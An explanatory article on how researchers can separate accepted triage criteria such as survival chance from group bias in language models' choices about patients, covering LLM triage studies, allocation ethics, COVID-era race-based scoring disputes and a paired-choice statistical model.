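# Telling accepted triage criteria from group bias in language models' decisions about patients

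## Triage, scarce treatment and what is asked of language models

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In emergency departments, a nurse decides within minutes of a patient's arrival whether they go straight to a treatment room or can wait. The decisions are harsher when intensive-care units run out of beds or ventilators, because a patient given lower priority may never get one. Both kinds of decision deliberately treat patients unequally. People accept that a patient with a blocked airway goes ahead of one with a sprained ankle, but they object if men regularly go ahead of women with the same blocked airway.

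Researchers now put such decisions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people ask the same systems how urgent their symptoms are. The answers often differ with the patient's race, sex, age or nationality. Some of that difference can come from criteria that medicine accepts, such as a better chance of survival, some from favouritism, and some from how the researcher worded the question.

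Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it, a 35-year-old woman and a 70-year-old man. A language model reads a short description of each and gives the bed to the woman. Its choice could reflect sound medical reasoning, prejudice or incidental wording in the descriptions.

### Rating, choosing and ranking

Research on language models and triage mixes three tasks that are easy to confuse: rating one patient's urgency, choosing between two patients, and ranking a whole list of patients.

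For rating, most studies borrow the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States use it. A nurse works through four questions in a fixed order:

- Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as a breathing tube or defibrillation? If so, the level is 1.
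- Is the patient at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- How many kinds of resources will a stable patient need before the department can admit, discharge or transfer them? Several kinds give level 3, one kind gives level 4 and none gives level 5. Three different blood tests count as one kind, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two.
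- Are the vital signs worrying? An adult heart rate above 100, for instance, or an oxygen saturation below 92%, sends the nurse back to consider a more urgent level.

A patient's level does not depend on who else is waiting or on how many years the patient has left to live. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that nurses in crowded departments have tended to misapply the index by assigning levels based on bed availability. If the woman and the man in the example are both in respiratory failure, both are at level 1, and the hospital still has to decide who gets the bed.

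In a choice task, the model reads about two patients and names one. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, used records of 228,104 real visits by children to two Californian hospitals. They paired children to whom clinicians had given different ESI levels and asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini which child was more urgent. The model agreed with the clinicians' levels 73% of the time. The researchers defend comparing pairs because triage is fundamentally about who goes before whom, which a level indicates only roughly. About 74% of the children in their data were in levels 3 and 4, so the scale does little to rank most of them. The clinicians' levels also gave each pair a reference answer, which the choice of who gets the last bed lacks.

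Ranking extends this to everyone in the waiting room. Models rank unreliably when they get the whole list at once, because the result changes with the length of the list and the order of the names. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, therefore asked three small open models about two cases at a time and combined the answers into a ranking. Thirty patients make 435 pairs. The answers may be inconsistent, since a model can put Ann before Bob, Bob before Carl, and Carl before Ann. Any method of combining them has to break such a cycle somewhere, and a patient's place in the ranking then depends on where the method breaks it.

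Pokharel and colleagues measure circularity with the coefficient ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triples in the model's answers and T_max is the largest number possible, which is 1,120 for thirty patients. The coefficient ranges from 0 (as many circular triples as possible) to 1 (none). On emergency records, the model with the fewest circular triples, a version of Llama, also gave the least repeatable ranking from one run to the next. They point out that neither measure tests fairness. A model that ranked every woman above every man, with a consistent order within each sex, would score 1 on the coefficient.

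A group difference can appear in one of these tasks and not in another. Suppose a model correctly rates five women and five men at level 3. The ratings don't differ by sex, but if the model breaks ties in favour of women, it ranks all five women first. Conversely, a model might consistently rate women one level too urgent and still always choose a man in cardiac arrest over a woman with a sprained wrist.

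Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation*, found a split of this kind in decisions about nurses rather than patients. Three models had to score two equally qualified nurses, one male and one female, and then assign one of them to a home visit. The two nurses got identical scores in 285 of 288 answers, but the model assigned Candidate A in all 288. Because each sex was Candidate A half the time, men and women were assigned equally often. If the researchers had always made the man Candidate A, the same behaviour would have looked like a total preference for men.

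Scores and choices sometimes agree. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, asked a GPT-5 model for both in 30,618 comparisons of patients, and in 95.1% of them the chosen patient also had the higher score. Their patients differed in at least two social details, whereas the nurses differed only in sex. This may explain the agreement, since a model can express a difference between patients in both its scores and its choice, but has to choose someone even when it rates them equally.

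### What a single choice leaves open

Why, then, did the model give the bed to the 35-year-old woman? There are at least six candidates.

- Survival: she is more likely to leave intensive care alive. Even if the description gives no prognosis, the model may infer one from age.
- Years of life: she has more of them ahead if she survives. This is a separate ground, since two patients can have the same chance of recovery and very different life expectancies.
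- Age as such: the model may favour the young whatever the expected benefit.
- Dependents: it may assume that a woman of 35 has children at home.
- Sex: it may favour women.
- Order: her description may simply have come first.

Some of these are widely accepted grounds for priority, some are disputed, and the last is not a valid ground. All are plausible. Gandhi and Balas told their model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, but being 90 instead of 60 still lowered a patient's chance of selection by 8.9 percentage points. In the same experiment, the model picked the patient listed first 76.6% of the time.

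Each of the six explanations, acting alone, would produce the answer "the woman", and so would most mixtures of them, so the choice is not evidence for one over another. Repeating the question does not help much, because it mainly shows how steady the answer is. When Gandhi and Balas put identical questions to the model thirty times each, it gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time overall, but only 76.7% of the time in one scenario. Even a perfectly steady answer would fit all six explanations, because the younger patient is also the woman, the one with the better outlook and, perhaps, the one listed first. Separating the explanations requires changing something in the case.

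The simplest change is to create a counterfactual pair, two versions of one case that differ in a single detail. For example, the 35-year-old could be made a man, with everything else unchanged. If the model then gives the bed to the 70-year-old, sex tipped the original decision. If it still chooses the 35-year-old, sex was not needed for the result, though it may have added weight to a choice that the other factors had already settled. The same method works for ratings. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) compares the ESI levels that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini assigned to the same emergency visit as it stood, with a positive detail about the patient added, and with a negative one added. Any shift in the level measures how the model responded to the added words.

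Removing the medical differences between patients also narrows the possible explanations for a model's choice. In these experiments, clinical equipoise means that the case describes the patients as equal in need, prognosis and expected benefit. (In research ethics, the term usually means genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better.) The choice over the last bed does not meet this definition, because the patients' ages alone suggest different prospects. Stating that both patients have the same chance of survival and would gain the same number of years would remove two of the six explanations, provided the model treats the statement as true.

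Most such experiments also require the model to name one patient. It may not call a tie, draw lots or decline, even in equipoise, where a lottery might well be the right answer. Forcing a choice makes small leanings visible, but it is a poor way to find out how many patients they would affect. Gandhi and Balas concede that their own format turns details that would otherwise have no effect into tie-breakers, and probably overstates how large the differences would be in a system that could decline to choose.

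### Reading an odds ratio

Results from choice experiments usually come as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A patient with a 50% chance of getting the bed has odds of 1, and one with a 75% chance has odds of 3. An odds ratio is the factor by which a detail of the case multiplies those odds, so a ratio of 1 means the detail has no effect.

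Gandhi and Balas report an odds ratio of 2.35 for a woman compared with a man, and they calculate an average gain in probability of 6.8 percentage points. The odds ratio alone could suggest a larger effect. Starting from an even chance, it raises the odds from 1 to 2.35. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds (2.35 / 3.35) gives a probability of about 70%, a gain of 20 percentage points.

The gap arises largely because the patient listed first tends to get the resource. If the first of two otherwise identical patients gets it 90% of the time, the odds are 9. Multiplying those odds by 2.35 gives about 21, which raises the chance only to 95.5% because it was already close to 100%. In second position, the chance starts at 10% and the same ratio raises it to about 21%. Averaged over both positions, the woman's chance goes from 50% to 58%. The 90% is made up to show the mechanism, but the example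 comes close to the published figure. An odds ratio is of little use for estimating how many decisions would change unless the starting probability is also known.

### How far language models have reached emergency triage

Researchers have tested language models for triage on a large scale, but the case for letting them decide alone remains weak. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues ran seven models on the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki and compared the models' ESI levels with those physicians had assigned at the time. DeepSeek came closest, matching the physician's level exactly in 59.4% of cases. It scored 0.467 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The fast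 version of GPT-5 scored 0.176. All seven models tended to overtriage, rating patients as more urgent than the physicians had. Nedos and colleagues recommend using the models only as an aid under a clinician's supervision.

Human triage decisions are an imperfect benchmark. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which users of the index assigned the right level 59% of the time, though the standard for the right level differed from the one used in Thessaloniki.

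The models in that evaluation date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Tests of the newer models can be much smaller. For example, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and four others on 50 written cases. Meanwhile, laypeople increasingly turn to language models for triage advice, as Bontrup (2026) notes in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*.

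Some emergency departments already use AI for triage. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) describes an evaluation in which nurses using a decision aid got better at spotting patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. But the wider evidence is limited. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage, covering machine learning and remote triage as well as language models, and concluded that AI triage needs trials in several hospitals and checks on how it performs for different groups before routine use. There is even less evidence for general practice. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, tabulate 22 studies of AI triage, of which 19 used real patient data from hospitals or emergency departments and none used real patient data from primary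 care.

Accuracy figures like those from Thessaloniki also provide almost no evidence about group bias. The hospital did not record ethnicity, and Nedos and colleagues gave the models each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs or level of consciousness, but not the patient's sex.

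## Which grounds for priority are accepted, and by whom

Medicine has no single agreed list of good reasons for giving one patient priority over another, so whether a model had a good reason to give the last bed to the 35-year-old depends on which reasons are accepted. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assessed eight candidate principles. They argue that doctors cannot avoid the question by relying on "medical need" alone, because facts about a patient's prognosis do not settle how much prognosis should matter. They call a principle insufficient if it omits a relevant consideration, and flawed if it includes an irrelevant one. In their view, a hospital can combine several insufficient principles into a workable policy, but a single flawed principle makes the whole policy flawed. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*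 points out that other ethicists dispute many of their verdicts.

The COVID-19 pandemic forced governments and medical bodies to take positions on which patients should get priority. They widely accept a patient's chance of surviving the immediate illness as a ground and widely reject race, sex and nationality as such. Most other grounds are contested, including age, having dependents and social disadvantage.

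### Urgency and the chance of survival

Urgency decides who goes first in an emergency department, and it also influences who receives donated livers and hearts. Someone about to die loses most by waiting, while doctors can usually treat a less ill patient later. Persad and colleagues object that in a lasting shortage, the patient who waits may never be treated. If a hospital gives a liver to the patient who is sickest today, another patient whose disease is progressing slowly may be just as sick next year and find no liver available. They also object that urgency ignores whether the treatment will work, so they reject it as a criterion for permanently scarce treatments. The first objection matters little in a waiting room where staff will eventually see everyone.

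*Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, March 2020) accepts urgency as a ground for priority in the pandemic only where treating the most urgent patients first also produces the most benefit. Sekulić, Likić and Matas (2020), writing from Zagreb, disagree in *How to allocate intensive care resources during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They argue that treating the most severely ill first respects each patient's right to life, whatever their age, but concede that this works only until new cases overrun the intensive-care units.

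At that point, priority depends on chance of survival. If a ventilator would probably save one patient and probably not save another, giving it to the first saves more lives, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. Emanuel and colleagues prioritize patients who could recover with treatment over those unlikely to recover even with it and those likely to recover without it. They would even move a ventilator from one patient to another with a better prognosis.

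The main objection is that people who are already ill or disabled lose out a second time. Doctors' predictions are also uncertain. Sekulić and colleagues say that nobody has the right to take a ventilator from one patient for another's sake while outcome prediction in intensive care is "still not an exact science".

Official bodies have mostly accepted prognosis as a criterion. *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (Joebges and Biller-Andorno, 2020) compared guidelines from Italy, Switzerland, Austria, Germany, the United Kingdom and Belgium, and found prognosis central to all of them. The guidelines differed on how far ahead doctors should look. The Swiss and Austrian guidelines covered only short-term survival, while the German and Italian ones allowed for longer-term prospects.

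Germany later wrote the narrow version into law. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), a 2022 statute required doctors to allocate intensive care during epidemics by current, short-term chance of survival alone. They could not consider age, disability or frailty, or take a ventilator away from a patient already using it. Parliament acted because people with severe disabilities had filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2021 that Parliament had to protect them. In 2025 the same court struck the statute down, ruling that the federal government had no power to regulate triage and so could not restrict doctors' professional freedom in this way. The judges did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable.

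### Life-years and age

Counting lives treats a patient who would live one more year the same as a patient who would live fifty. Counting life-years corrects this, but it ignores who gets the years. Persad and colleagues compare saving one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, with saving three 70-year-olds, who would live another 10 years each, or 30 in total. They leave open which is better. Counting life-years also favours any group that tends to live longer, such as women.

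Emanuel and colleagues treat life-years as a secondary aim, to be considered only when patients have similar chances of survival. They would exclude quality of life because collecting the information takes time and using it raises ethical and legal problems. *Among equity and dignity*, a review of COVID-19 guidelines, reports that European practice varied, with some authors counting lives, others life-years, and others quality-adjusted life-years.

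Age can matter even when neither survival nor life-years differ. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old would each live exactly five more years with treatment. Under the "fair innings" argument, associated with the health economist Alan Williams, everyone is entitled to a certain length of life and those who have not yet had it should come first, so the 30-year-old gets the treatment. Persad and colleagues defend a variant, the complete lives system, which gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chances of treatment. Infants get less priority than adolescents because adolescents have already received years of care and education and have formed plans that need a full life to carry out.

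Persad and colleagues reject the charge that favouring the young is ageist. They argue that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so such a rule treats people equally over their whole lives, which a rule favouring one sex or race cannot do. This is a good argument, but it does not fully answer the objection that a 70-year-old who wants to live also stands to lose everything. *Combatting Covid-19* calls a related vaccine proposal, which gave extra weight to preventing early deaths, "unethically selective".

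Official positions conflict on whether age should affect priority. The Italian intensive-care society wrote in 2020 that an age limit "may ultimately need to be set". The Swiss guideline did not accept age as a criterion in itself, yet it excluded patients over 85 from intensive care once no beds were free. The German and Belgian guidance opposed deciding on age alone. The British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, also opposed this, because a younger patient with other illnesses may have a worse chance than an older one. Even Emanuel and Persad, who had defended priority for the young in 2009, supported it in the pandemic only where it also maximised benefits.

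An age effect in a language model is therefore not necessarily prejudice. Gandhi and Balas's model disfavoured 90-year-olds although the patients in the case stood to benefit equally. The fair innings argument would support that choice, but Germany's 2022 statute would not have allowed doctors to make it.

### Dependents, useful work and being worst off

The argument for giving priority to patients with dependents is that a parent's death also harms the children. But this ranks patients by their place in other people's lives. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by social worth and dependents, and favoured parents and churchgoers. Critics said the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure", referring to the solitary American writer. Persad and colleagues agree with the critics. The 2020 German guideline ruled out social criteria,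 whereas the Australian health department included people with dependents among those to favour when medical benefit did not decide between patients.

The case for giving health workers priority is a narrower one, based on their usefulness. A nurse who recovers can save other patients, and Emanuel and colleagues stress that this priority does not imply the nurse is worthier than anyone else. They also want to recognise the risks health workers take. But a nurse who needs a ventilator may not return to work before the crisis ends, and powerful people may get themselves classed as essential. Persad and colleagues accept usefulness as a ground for priority only in some public health emergencies. Of the six European guidelines, only the Swiss one gave health staff any preference.

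Many ethicists also hold that the worst off have a special claim, but they disagree about who that is. It could be the patient who is sickest now, the one who has lived the fewest years, or the one whom poverty or discrimination has held back. Under any of these definitions, a hospital may have to give a scarce treatment to the patients who would benefit least from it. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* notes that helping the worst off can also conflict directly with maximising short-term survival. Emanuel and colleagues support priority for the sickest or the youngest only when it coincides with maximising benefit.

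Social disadvantage is the most contested ground for priority. Persad and colleagues think priority for the young has an appeal that priority for women, poor people or minorities lacks, because everyone passes through every age. But the Australian department included vulnerable groups in its list for cases where medical benefit was equal.

### Queues, lotteries and ties

Intensive-care units ordinarily fill their beds in order of arrival. Defenders call this a natural lottery, and it spares doctors from taking treatment away from one patient to help another. Persad and colleagues reply that it favours people who are well informed, travel quickly and can take time off work. Emanuel and colleagues add that it would penalise people who fell ill later because they followed public health advice. *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, on a form of artificial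 heart and lung support, describes an approach that uses order of arrival while supply is sufficient and switches to saving the most lives when supply runs short. None of the six European guidelines endorsed order of arrival. The German statute partly restored it, however, by letting patients keep a ventilator they already had even if someone with better prospects arrived.

Drawing lots gives everyone an equal chance, takes little time and is hard to corrupt. But it ignores all differences between patients, including whether one would gain 40 years of life and the other four months. Persad and colleagues would use it only to choose between roughly equal candidates.

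Official advice diverges most when two patients have the same medical prospects:

- Emanuel and colleagues recommend a lottery for patients with similar prognoses. They would also give some preference to health workers and to people who had volunteered for COVID-19 research.
- The Swiss guideline explicitly rejects lotteries, and none of the other five argues for one.
- The British Medical Association puts workers in essential services first.
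- The Australian health department favours vulnerable groups, people with dependents and frontline medical workers.
- An American expert panel on mass critical care suggests priority for children and pregnant women, because saving them probably saves more life-years.

*Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) summarises the British, Australian and American positions. None of the five positions uses sex as a tie-breaker, although pregnancy applies only to one sex. So when a model favours a woman over a man in equipoise, it matters whether the case rules out pregnancy and dependents or leaves them unspecified.

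### Race, sex and nationality

The case against giving priority by race, sex or nationality is that being white, male or Norwegian does not make a ventilator work better or give anyone a stronger claim to live. Some ethicists defend the use of age because people pass through different ages over their lives, but that reasoning does not extend to race or sex. Chan and colleagues take the British Medical Association's principle that "everyone matters equally" to exclude a patient's race, gender and economic status as grounds for priority.

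A patient's group can still be medically relevant. Utah's health department once gave men extra priority for COVID-19 drugs because its data showed that they were more likely to be hospitalized. The department was using sex to predict expected benefit, which is an accepted criterion, and was not treating men's lives as worth more. The most disputed triage policies of the pandemic applied the same reasoning to race.

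### Counting race to offset disadvantage

In late 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised three new treatments for people at high risk of severe COVID-19, which were briefly in short supply. In New York, state officials told doctors to sort eligible patients into five groups by vaccination, age and risk factors, and to favour those with more risk factors. They added that "non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity should be considered a risk factor". They attributed the added risk to longstanding health and social inequities, in wording reproduced in Affordable Care Act Litigation's *COVID Risk Factors*.

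Utah used a points system to decide who qualified for monoclonal antibody treatment for COVID. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* (2022), a patient received half a point for each decade of age, one or two for certain illnesses, one for being male and two for being a patient of colour, which was as many points as for forty years of age. An unvaccinated patient needed 7.5 points to qualify. If two unvaccinated patients of the same age and sex, with the same illnesses, each had 6 points before race was counted, the patient of colour would qualify with 8 points and the white patient would not qualify.

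Minnesota's health department also gave minority patients two points, as the Wisconsin broadcaster WPR reported. At SSM Health, a hospital group in four states, patients needed 20 points for antibody treatment and non-white patients started with seven. Wisconsin barred race as a factor.

Two arguments support such policies. The first is that race helps predict risk. Utah's updated figures showed a risk of hospitalisation at least 40% higher for Latino patients, 50% higher for Asian Americans, 80% higher for Indigenous people and 130% higher for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. If a score leaves out a known predictor, some of the drugs go to people who need them less. But race adds useful information only if the extra risk remains after accounting for age, diabetes, obesity and the other factors in the score. The second argument is that if discrimination and poverty made some people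 more vulnerable, fairness may require giving them some priority to compensate. Leading medical and public health organisations backed New York in court, according to Democracy Forward, the legal group that filed their briefs.

The policies' defenders also stressed that race was one factor among many. A spokesman for Utah's health department said in *Utah health officials say review of COVID treatment scoring* that nobody qualified automatically because of race.

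Opponents replied that race causes none of this risk. In Pacific Legal Foundation's *New Yorkers file lawsuit challenging racially discriminatory COVID-19 treatment guidelines*, the plaintiffs' lawyer Wen Fa called for allocation by need and scientific criteria instead of "arbitrary racial classifications". The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that New York had put race on a par with obesity and cancer. Utah's figures lend some support to the charge that using race is crude, since the state gave the same two points to groups whose added risk ranged from 40% to 130%. But a predictor can be accurate without being a cause, so the lack of a biological cause does not refute the predictive argument.

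The policies did not last, though no court found them unlawful. Minnesota removed race in January 2022 just as a conservative group challenged its rules, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022). Later that month, after the advocacy group America First Legal threatened to sue, Utah dropped its points for both race and sex, citing "legal concerns", although neither America First Legal nor the scheme's best-known television critic had objected to priority for men. The Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022) removed race from the score but stated that data on more than 188,000 infected residents again showed higher risk in certain racial and ethnic groups. Utah's officials said they would instead place the drugs where people in those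 communities could easily reach them.

In *Roberts v. Bassett; Jacobson v. Bassett* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that three white plaintiffs in the New York cases lacked standing because they had not shown an actual or imminent injury. None of them had caught COVID-19 during the shortage. The judges listed nine things that would all have to happen before the policy could harm them, from a positive test during a new shortage to a doctor refusing treatment because of their race. The judges emphasised that they had not considered whether the policy was lawful, though one of them, José Cabranes, added that a plaintiff with standing might raise "portentous legal issues". In *Jonathan Roberts, et al. v. James V. McDonald* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the ruling on standing in place.

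Other proposals replace race with neighbourhood deprivation, for example by giving more priority to patients from areas with high poverty and poor housing. This avoids classifying anyone by race and comes closer to the suspected causes. But neighbourhood deprivation is an average, so using it would benefit a wealthy patient in a poor district but not a poor patient in a wealthy one.

Disadvantage is harder to account for when allocating ventilators. A group at higher risk of severe illness gains priority for an early drug, because the drug can prevent more harm in that group. If the same disadvantage also lowers the group's chance of surviving intensive care, the group loses priority for a ventilator. Emanuel and colleagues accept this reversal for age, putting older people ahead for vaccines and often behind for ventilators. Some ethicists would reduce its effect on disadvantaged patients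 by improving their triage scores, partly because the errors in survival scores can differ by race. The hospital may then pass over a patient with a better predicted chance of survival. Germany's 2022 statute would have ruled out an adjustment made purely to compensate for disadvantage, since it allowed doctors to consider only the chance of survival.

The predictive and justice arguments also have different implications in tests of language models. If a case states that two patients face the same risk and would benefit equally, race adds no predictive information, so the predictive argument gives no reason to favour either patient. The justice argument might still give one. If a model prefers a Black patient in that case, Utah's reasoning about risk does not explain the preference, but the model could be applying a principle of redress that some ethicists defend and most official guidance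 does not adopt.

### What the public thinks

The fullest evidence on ventilators comes from two surveys that Chan and colleagues ran in the United Kingdom in 2020. In June they asked 525 people to name features that doctors should or should not consider when there are too few ventilators. People most often named age as relevant (81%), followed by general health (73%) and prospect of recovery (72%), while 36% named dependents. They most often named race as a feature to ignore (56%), followed by gender (45%). These figures reflect what came to mind, and the instructions had used age as an example.

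In November and December they gave 30 features to another 505 people, who rated each from −3 (strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favour). More than three-quarters said that being female or belonging to a racial minority should make no difference. Opinion on several other features was far more divided:

| Feature of the patient | Counts in favour | Makes no difference | Counts against |
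|---|---|---|---|
| Has several dependents | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Is frail | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| Is a UK citizen | 41% | 55% | 4% |
| Is disabled | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Has a low chance of survival | 28% | 21% | 51% |

Medical bodies agree on survival more than on any other criterion, yet the last row shows that barely half of the respondents would count a low chance of survival against a patient, and more than a quarter would count it in the patient's favour. Most respondents (84%) counted waiting time in a patient's favour. Nationality had much more support than the official consensus would suggest. It does not reliably show who pays for the health service, because foreign residents also pay and some citizens do not.

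Results on age depend heavily on the question. In the second British survey, only 21% counted being older against a patient, and the average rating slightly favoured the older patient. Huseynov, Palma and Nayga (2020), in *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19*, asked each of 586 Americans recruited online to divide 100 ventilators among ten age groups with similarly severe symptoms. Respondents gave more to the groups under 40 and fewer to those over 60, and older respondents also favoured the young. The researchers did not specify prognosis, so some respondents may have been choosing the patients they thought most likely to survive.

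Question format may matter as much for patient characteristics that people seem neutral about. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who says disability should make no difference might still pick the non-disabled patient if they had to choose between that patient and a disabled one.

These majorities don't make a criterion defensible, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, though they argue that publicly funded hospitals should be somewhat responsive to the public and need its trust. Their respondents answered without hearing the arguments for and against, and 46% would have given a patient lower priority for having committed a violent crime, which has no bearing on whether the ventilator will work. Seattle's preference for parents and churchgoers would probably have had majority support locally, but fair rules also have to protect patients whom the majority dislikes or overlooks.

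## How a criterion and a group preference leave different traces in the data

Even if everyone agreed that chance of survival is a good reason to give a patient the last intensive-care bed and that sex is not, researchers would still have to work out which of the two influenced a language model's choices. Counting how often each group gets the bed is not enough, because a model that considers only survival can produce the same count as one that favours a group. Researchers therefore collect many choices between pairs of patients and estimate how much survival and group membership each affect the choices.

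### The paired-choice model

Here the patients are A and B, and the groups are X and Y. A short equation gives the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the language model will choose A. A value of 0 means an even chance, a positive value means the model is more likely to choose A, and a negative value means it is more likely to choose B.

log-odds of choosing A = p + b × (S_A − S_B) + g × (G_A − G_B) + h × (S_A × G_A − S_B × G_B)

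S is how far a patient's chance of survival is above 50%, in units of 10 percentage points, so an 80% chance gives S = 3. G is 1 for a patient in group X and 0 for a patient in group Y.

- The position term, p, captures any pull towards the patient listed first. If A and B are identical, every other term is zero and only p remains.
- The weight of the criterion, b, is the change in log-odds for each 10 points by which A's survival chance exceeds B's.
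- The weight of the group label, g, is the change in log-odds when A belongs to X, B belongs to Y and both have S = 0, a 50% chance of survival.
- The interaction, h, is the extra weight that survival carries for patients in group X. If h is zero, survival counts equally for both groups and g is the same at every level of survival.

If b = 0.8 and the other terms are zero, a patient whose survival chance is 10 points higher than the other patient's has log-odds of 0.8 of getting the bed. That is odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a 69% chance. A 20-point difference raises the chance to 83%.

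When h is zero, dividing g by b gives the value of the group label in terms of the criterion. If g is 0.4 and b is 0.8, the ratio is 0.5, or 5 points of survival, so a patient in group Y needs a survival chance 5 points higher to be level with a patient in group X. The ratio is often easier to compare across language models than g alone. If a second model answers more erratically, so that both weights are half as large, g is 0.2 and b is 0.4, but the label is still worth 5 points.

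A researcher can calculate the ratio of g to b only if the experiment varies the criterion. Gandhi and Balas fitted an equation of this kind, with a separate position term for each of their seven scenarios but no interactions. Their odds ratio of 2.35 for women corresponds to a g of about 0.85, but their patients all had the same stated prognosis, so b cannot be estimated. That preference would be equivalent to about 11 points of survival for a model with b = 0.8 and about 43 points for a model with b = 0.2.

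In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring the ratio because they tested labels against a stated medical difference. They told four language models that treatment had an 85% chance of working for Person A and a slightly lower chance for Person B, and that each would gain about 20 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted for health) if it worked. The models gave each patient a probability of getting priority, then did so again after reading a sentence that contrasted the two patients socially.

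When Person B's chance of treatment success was 82.5%, 2.5 percentage points below Person A's, B's expected benefit was smaller by half a quality-adjusted life-year. GPT-5-mini still often switched to Person B when B was labeled a caregiver or lower-income. Most labels had less effect when the gap was 1.25 quality-adjusted life-years, and none had a meaningful effect when it was 5.

The last result has two possible explanations. The models may use social details only to break near-ties, which would be an interaction between the label and the size of the medical gap. Or g may stay the same but become hard to see, because any given odds ratio adds little to a probability close to zero.

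### Three worked cases

The following cases use invented numbers and assume no position effect.

Let b = 0.8 and g = 0, so that survival chances affect the language model's choices but group membership does not. If the patient from group X has a survival chance 10 points higher in every pair, group X wins 69% of the choices. The totals alone would show a large advantage for X, even though there is no group preference. If the lead varied from pair to pair but still averaged 10 points, the figure would be slightly lower. For example, with no lead in half the pairs and a 20-point lead in the other half, X would win about 67%.

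**A preference that doesn't show in the totals.** Now suppose g = 0.8 and patients from X have a survival chance 10 percentage points lower. The two effects cancel, so each group gets the bed 50% of the time and the totals look fair. But whenever X gets the bed, it goes to the patient less likely to survive, so over 100 pairs about five fewer patients survive than if the bed had always gone to the one with the better chance. With g = 0, X would have gotten the bed 31% of the time, and the loss would have been about three.

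**A criterion that counts more for one group.** In the third case, each 10 points of survival above 50% adds 0.8 for a patient in X but 0.4 for a patient in Y. In the equation, b is 0.4, h is 0.4 and g is 0. If both patients have a 50% chance of survival, neither gains anything and each gets the bed half the time. If both have an 80% chance, the patient in X gains 2.4 and the patient in Y gains 1.2. The difference of 1.2 gives the patient in X a 77% chance of getting the bed.

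| Case | X wins when both have a 50% chance of survival | X wins when both have an 80% chance | X wins over the pairs as they come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better survival, no preference | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| Hidden preference | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| Criterion counts more for X | 50% | 77% | Depends on the patients |

Comparing patients with equal survival chances is enough to tell the first two cases apart, but it can miss the third if the researcher tests only one level of survival. If the same weights apply below 50%, the result reverses when both patients have a 20% chance, and X wins only 23% of the time. An average over all levels, such as the average marginal component effect that many choice experiments report, could then be zero even though group membership matters in most pairs.

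### Controlling for too little and too much

If a researcher has records of a model's choices but no information on survival, the estimate of g would be 0.8 in the first case, where the true value is 0, and 0 in the second, where the true value is 0.8. This error is called omitted-variable bias. It arises when the analysis leaves out something that influences the decision and differs between the groups, so the group coefficient includes its effect.

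Controlling for everything on record can create the opposite problem. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an American employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Comparing only Black and white employees with the same schooling would have hidden much of the racial gap, because it would have treated the diploma as a legitimate reason to promote one employee over another. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias.

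The same thing could happen in triage if a language model gave an extra 0.8 to patients with private insurance, which 75% of group X and 25% of group Y have. If the patients were otherwise identical, the model would choose the patient from X about 60% of the time. Once the researcher controlled for insurance, g would be zero. This would correctly show that the model doesn't respond to the group label itself, but not that it treats the groups fairly, because insurance has no bearing on who will survive.

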